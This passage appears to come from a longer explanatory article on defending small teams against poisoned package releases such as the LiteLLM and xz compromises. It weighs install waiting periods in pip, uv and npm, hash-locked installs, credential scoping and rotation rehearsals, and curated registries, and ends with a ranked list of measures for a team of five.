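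Removing a release does not help an operator that has already installed it. PyPI lets anyone download a package without an account, so it can count downloads but has no list of users to notify. A security firm that finds the malware knows even less about who installed it. Either can publish a warning, but each operator still has to see it, recognise a package it may never have chosen and find out what its machines installed on a particular day. A company with a security team can assign people to that work within the hour, but in a company of five it may have to wait until the one developer who understands the build is free.

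## Protection for operators with little security capacity

A team of five can rarely assign anyone to a warning within an hour, but several measures protect it without requiring anyone to judge whether code is malicious. The easiest measures keep very new releases off its machines. Others limit what a poisoned release could steal or reduce the work needed after a warning.

### Installing only what the lockfile lists

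A lockfile with hashes stops new code from arriving by accident. The team keeps the file with its source code, and every build installs from it in pip's hash-checking mode, so each build gets exactly the same files until a developer regenerates the lockfile. This also delays ordinary fixes, so someone has to set aside time for updates, perhaps an hour every two weeks.

The lockfile protects only the installs that use it. Paterson points out in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that project settings are easy to bypass by accident, since a single "pip install litellm" typed outside the project could have infected a developer's machine. A container image requested as "latest" also bypasses the lockfile. The team can instead request an image by its digest (a hash of the image) and a GitHub component by its commit hash.

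The remaining weak moment is when a developer regenerates the lockfile, and a waiting period covers it.

### Waiting periods in pip, uv and npm

A waiting period makes the installer ignore releases younger than a set age. According to *package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026), five JavaScript package managers added this option within six months, and the main Python installers now have it too.

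| Installer | Setting | Waits counted in days since | Way to make an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| pip | uploaded-prior-to | Version 26.1, 2026 | Override for one command |
| uv | exclude-newer | Version 0.9.17, December 2025 | A separate date or wait for one package |
| npm | min-release-age | Version 11.10.0, February 2026 | A list of exempt packages, since 11.17.0 |

In pip's configuration file, the line "uploaded-prior-to = P3D" excludes everything uploaded in the last three days. PyPI recommends setting this waiting period for the whole machine instead of one project, so that it applies to every use of pip or uv. It then also covers the stray command that Paterson describes and packages that a coding agent installs with those tools. Build machines and containers have their own configuration, so the team has to set the waiting period there too.

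Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates to developers, now waits three days by default before suggesting a new version. SecurityWeek quotes GitHub's reasoning that most of these attacks are over within three days and that a longer wait would hold updates back unnecessarily. The delay applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes, so a developer who installs a package by hand still gets the newest version.

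A wait can also fail because it is counted from the wrong date. Nesbitt notes that for GitHub components, Dependabot uses the date of the commit behind a tag, so a version committed 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day wait. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* treats the Trivy attack as a different kind of case, because the attackers moved existing version tags instead of publishing a new version. Only a fixed commit hash would have protected a project against that.

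### How much a wait would have prevented

If a poisoned release stays available for a time T and an operator waits for a time w, the operator can still install it during

max(0, T − w)

The longest exposure among the LiteLLM and Telnyx releases was 3 hours and 42 minutes, so an operator who waited three days before installing new releases would have avoided exposure in all of those attacks. The xz backdoor stayed hidden for 34 days, so a three-day wait would have left 31 days of exposure, and a seven-day wait would have left 27.

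Debian's experience with xz shows the same limit. New packages normally wait two to ten days before moving from the "unstable" branch to "testing". The backdoor got through that wait and reached testing, but it did not reach the slower-moving stable release.

The best available count of past supply chain attacks covers only ten, examined by William Woodruff, the engineer who argued in November 2025 that everyone should use waiting periods. According to Nesbitt, eight had a window of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked most of them. If the ten were a random sample, the true share of attacks with a window that short could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. The sample was not random, and any such list leaves out undiscovered attacks, which a short wait is least likely to stop.

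insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, replied a day later to Woodruff's description of waits as free, easy and very effective, and accepted only "easy". That is too harsh for attacks like those on LiteLLM, where the times are known and the arithmetic is simple. It is fairer as a comment on supply chain attacks in general, because nobody has yet measured how well waits work in practice.

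In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) studied who uses waits before updating to new releases, and left the effectiveness of waits to later work. They found 135 adopters among 1,462 popular repositories, before Dependabot introduced a default wait of three days. Seven days accounted for 64.3 per cent of the general waits that adopters set. This may be weak evidence about the best length, because warnings from a checking tool prompted many of the adoptions, and one such tool, zizmor, has a seven-day minimum by default. One repository had no wait because the setting was misspelled, so a team should test its own wait by requesting a package released that morning.

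### If everyone waits

Paterson objects that waiting to install an update works only because other operators install it immediately. Those operators serve as unpaid testers, and the registry removes a bad release after some of them have been harmed. If everyone waited, no one would be testing new releases in this way.

Suppose all operators wait for a time w. Let S be the time after publication at which a scanner or researcher would recognise the malware, and D the time that users would need to notice it once they started installing. Discovery comes at the earlier of S and w + D, which leaves operators exposed for

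min(S, w + D) − w

or not at all if the result is negative. When S is shorter than w, the wait protects everybody although nobody has installed the release. If no scanner would ever recognise the malware, the exposure is D, the same as if nobody had waited.

Users or victims discovered six of the eight compromises in the earlier table of discoveries, which supports Paterson. Examining releases without deploying them has a stronger record in 2026. Security firms reportedly recognised the October LiteLLM release within six minutes, and the security firm Aikido discovered the May campaign that included the poisoned mistralai package. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) went online at 13:41 UTC on October 21, 18 minutes after PyPI removed the release. Operators therefore benefited from the scanning mainly because PyPI removed the release, whether or not they read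 the report.

A malicious release may be detectable in more ways than the one that exposed it. A crash exposed the March malware, but a scanner that checks for new startup files could have found the same evidence without a victim. Willison (2026) reproduces the check that followed the crash, in which Claude downloaded a fresh copy into an isolated container and found the startup file by inspecting the wheel. A scanner would have needed a suitable rule to do this. Datadog cautions about its own GuardDog that such tools detect only the signs that someone has written rules for.

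xz is the better example for Paterson, because the clue was a delay on a running machine. But a commenter in the forum thread *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* raises a benefit of waiting that needs no victims: it gives maintainers time to notice a release that they never made.

If everyone waited before installing updates, they would therefore probably keep most of the protection against crude credential theft, but hidden backdoors would be discovered later by roughly the length of the wait. Waiting is still far from universal, and waits vary widely. Nesbitt lists two hours for automatic updates to extensions of the code editor VS Code and 21 days for Snyk's automatic upgrades. A team of five that waits does very little to reduce everyone else's chance of early detection, since only a tiny share of the downloads of the poisoned LiteLLM versions led to a report.

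### Security fixes that cannot wait

The main drawback of waiting to install updates is that it delays security fixes. In 2026 LiteLLM published at least five numbered vulnerabilities, with fixes in three stable versions (1.83.0, 1.83.7 and 1.84.0). A three-day wait without exceptions would have left a gateway open to known flaws for nine extra days in total, and a seven-day wait for 21. Some of that delay matters less, because LiteLLM released its fix for one database flaw before announcing the flaw, so an operator who waited a few days might still have updated before most attackers knew of it. Operators will have less time if attackers use AI agents to read each patch as it appears.

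Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, therefore skip the wait for security updates by default. One participant in the forum thread worries that exempting fixes would encourage attackers to disguise malware as a fix. The danger is real if the exemption depends on how the publisher labels a release, but smaller if it depends on an advisory that someone outside the project has reviewed.

When an urgent fix appears, a developer can read the advisory, name the exact version and set pip's wait to zero for that one command. This also removes the wait for any dependencies the command installs, so the developer could install a poisoned one along with the fix. uv can limit the exception to a single package, which is safer.

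Waiting to install updates can also keep operators on a version with an ordinary bug for longer. According to LiteLLM, its version 1.91.0 broke prompt caching for some customers in July, doubling or tripling their daily spending, and version 1.91.2 fixed the bug six days later. An operator with a seven-day wait could have installed 1.91.0 when its wait ended, then had to wait another week for the fix. Nesbitt reports that developers of the Dart package installer are discussing whether to skip versions that are quickly replaced, but for now a person has to notice the problem and make an exception to the wait.

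### Limiting what a poisoned release can take

If a poisoned release goes undetected for longer than the team waits before installing updates, it will reach the team's machines, and the damage will then depend on what it can access there.

Each key should give access to as little as possible. Help Net Security reports that in a few of the October victims' environments, the attackers tested stolen Amazon keys and then listed the account's roles, users and other access keys. A key that could only call one model would not have let them list these. A spending limit also caps the charges a thief can run up with a model provider.

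Keys that expire quickly are even less useful to a thief. The attackers began testing the stolen keys about four and a half hours after the theft, when a one-hour key would already have expired. However, malware that is still running can steal the next key, and many model providers issue only keys that last until someone revokes them. With those keys, operators have to rely on the narrow permissions and the spending limit to reduce the damage.

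Builds rarely need production secrets. A machine can install packages and assemble an image without any, and tests can use fake keys or keys with a very low limit. The production machine receives its keys when the application starts. Keeping production keys out of builds and tests may take a small team a few days. This would have protected a company that ran the poisoned March release only in a test job, but not one that also ran it in production, where the gateway has to hold real keys.

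An outbound allowlist on the production machine can prevent stolen keys from leaving. A gateway that uses four model providers needs to reach little besides those providers and its own database. Such a list would have blocked the lookalike domains that received the stolen data in both LiteLLM attacks. It is less effective on build machines, which usually have to reach GitHub, where the October malware looked for further instructions. It also fails when the malware uses a permitted service, as the postmark-mcp package did by copying emails through Postmark. An agent that browses the web can't work with a short list, so the team should run it on a separate machine with few keys.

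Operators can also block install scripts for JavaScript packages with little effort. Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* says this stops malware like Shai-Hulud at installation, but breaks some legitimate packages and does nothing about code that runs later. The LiteLLM malware ran after installation in both attacks.

The team can also install fewer packages. Suppose each dependency has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of delivering a poisoned release to the team. With 200 dependencies, the yearly chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. With 50, it is about 5 per cent. LiteLLM escaped the May attack on mistralai because it doesn't use Mistral's package. A company that uses a single model provider could drop the gateway and send its requests directly to the provider. The Decoder reports that Jim Fan, an AI director at Nvidia, recommended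 lean custom code over sprawling dependency chains in response to the March attack. The team then has to maintain that code itself, which is reasonable for a few dozen lines that send a request but unwise for something like encryption.

### Preparing for an advisory

When a warning names gateway 1.4.3, the team first has to find out whether it ever installed that version. This takes minutes with an inventory of what each machine actually ran. The lockfile's history already provides most of that inventory, because a developer can search it for the version number. Menow stresses that the inventory must include deployed containers as well as packages, so the team should record the image's digest each time it starts a container.

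Logs record information that the lockfile does not. After the March attack, LiteLLM gave users scripts for checking whether they had installed the bad versions. Keeping copies of build logs in cheap storage for a year costs a small team almost nothing and lets it search them if a warning comes late. ITmedia reports that GMO Flatt Security also advised checking records of outgoing connections and address lookups after the October attack. These records can show whether a machine contacted the attackers, but IT-Administrator cites LiteLLM as saying that finding no trace on a machine does not prove it is safe.

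The slowest part is usually replacing the credentials. Removing the library does not cancel a key that someone has already copied. If an affected machine could reach 30 credentials and one person needs ten minutes to replace each, the work takes five hours, longer than the October attackers waited before testing what they had stolen. The team can shorten the work by keeping a list of every credential, the machines that can read it and the steps for replacing it, starting with the credentials that could do the most damage if stolen. The list must not contain the secrets themselves.

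A rehearsal shows where the list is wrong. Twice a year, a developer can pick one machine, assume a thief has everything on it, and replace those credentials while someone else keeps time. This will probably break something, such as a forgotten job that still uses the old key, and it is better to find that out in a rehearsal than during a real attack. The last step is to try each old key and confirm that it no longer works. LiteLLM's October compromise began with an old key that nobody had checked this way.

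In a real incident, the team should isolate the machine before revoking any credentials, because some malware destroys files when its victim revokes a token. The team should then rebuild the machine from a clean image and use a different computer to replace the credentials.

### What registries can do for everyone

Waiting to install a new release helps only if someone blocks a poisoned one in the meantime, which PyPI does through its quarantine. The quarantine does not block copies in company caches or on other registries.

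In July 2026, PyPI also began refusing new files for releases older than 14 days, according to *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026). Projects could previously add files to a release at any time, so an attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious wheel to a version published a year earlier. An operator who had pinned that version but not its hash might then have received the new file, since pip chooses whichever of a release's files suits the machine best. PyPI knows of no case in which anyone exploited this gap.

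The rule inconveniences few projects. Among the 15,000 most popular, PyPI found only 56 that had added a file for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days old. But PyPI tells users not to rely on the rule yet, because they cannot check whether a release has closed. One participant in the developers' discussion, *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, concedes that the limit does not prevent supply chain attacks. Operators who check hashes were already safe from this method, but the limit gives some protection to people who pin versions without hashes, and it makes the clean-up easier.

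Paterson would go further and have the registry hold back every new release for a few days. During that time, scanners could examine the release, anyone could read the changes, and the maintainers would be notified in case they hadn't made the release themselves. This would protect operators who never configure anything, and it would answer his own objection, because nobody would have to be the first to install a release. The registry would need staff to speed up urgent fixes, and Paterson suggests paying for them with fees for faster commercial reviews. A small Ruby registry, gem.coop, already offers a version of this, with a separate address that holds back new packages for 48 hours.

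A company can buy something similar from a curated registry, which sits between the operator and the public registry and passes on only approved releases. GMO Flatt Security sells such a service with a three-day quarantine and, according to ITmedia, says that none of its users were harmed in October. The claim is plausible, but any three-day hold, including one set for free in pip or uv, would have had the same result. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that waiting does not identify malicious behaviour and that a filter should also inspect releases. Sonatype sells such a filter, but its argument is right about malware that is still undetected when the wait ends, provided the filter recognises it.

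A curated registry shifts the team's trust to the registry's operator, who decides what counts as safe and can make mistakes. The operator also becomes a target, since anyone who breaks in can reach all its customers at once. The team can instead run its own registry, as *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends for production systems, but then somebody has to approve each version. In a team of five, that person will usually approve whatever a colleague needs. The private registry would still keep a useful record of who installed what.

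### An order of priority for a team of five

The list below ranks measures by how much they prevent per hour of work. It leaves out malware scanners because the team has nobody to review their alarms.

1. **Set a waiting period of at least three days on every laptop and build machine**, with exceptions for security fixes. This takes about an hour and would have kept all the poisoned LiteLLM and Telnyx packages out. Seven days is better for routine updates if someone follows the security advisories.
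2. **Install only from a lockfile with hashes, and request container images by digest.** This takes about a day. It closes the route that pip's waiting period leaves open, since operators who fetched LiteLLM's "latest" image in October would have received the malware whatever pip's settings were.
3. **Keep build logs and image digests for a year.** The team can arrange this on the same day. It comes early because nobody can recover a deleted log after a warning arrives.
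4. **Remove production secrets from builds, then narrow the remaining keys and cap their spending.** This takes longer than the first three steps together, but it still helps when a compromise stays hidden for weeks and the waiting period has failed.
5. **List the credentials and rehearse replacing them.** The list is much shorter after step 4, so the rehearsal takes less time and is more likely to happen.
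6. **Restrict outgoing connections from the gateway.** The gateway holds the most valuable keys and contacts few addresses, which makes it the easiest machine to restrict. Build machines can wait.
7. **Remove dependencies when the code around them needs work anyway.** The benefit is lasting, but a hurried rewrite can introduce more faults than it removes.
8. **Consider a curated registry last.** It costs money and adds a party to trust, and the free waiting period already provides much of its benefit. It moves up the list if the team has customers who require it, or if nobody will maintain the first two steps.
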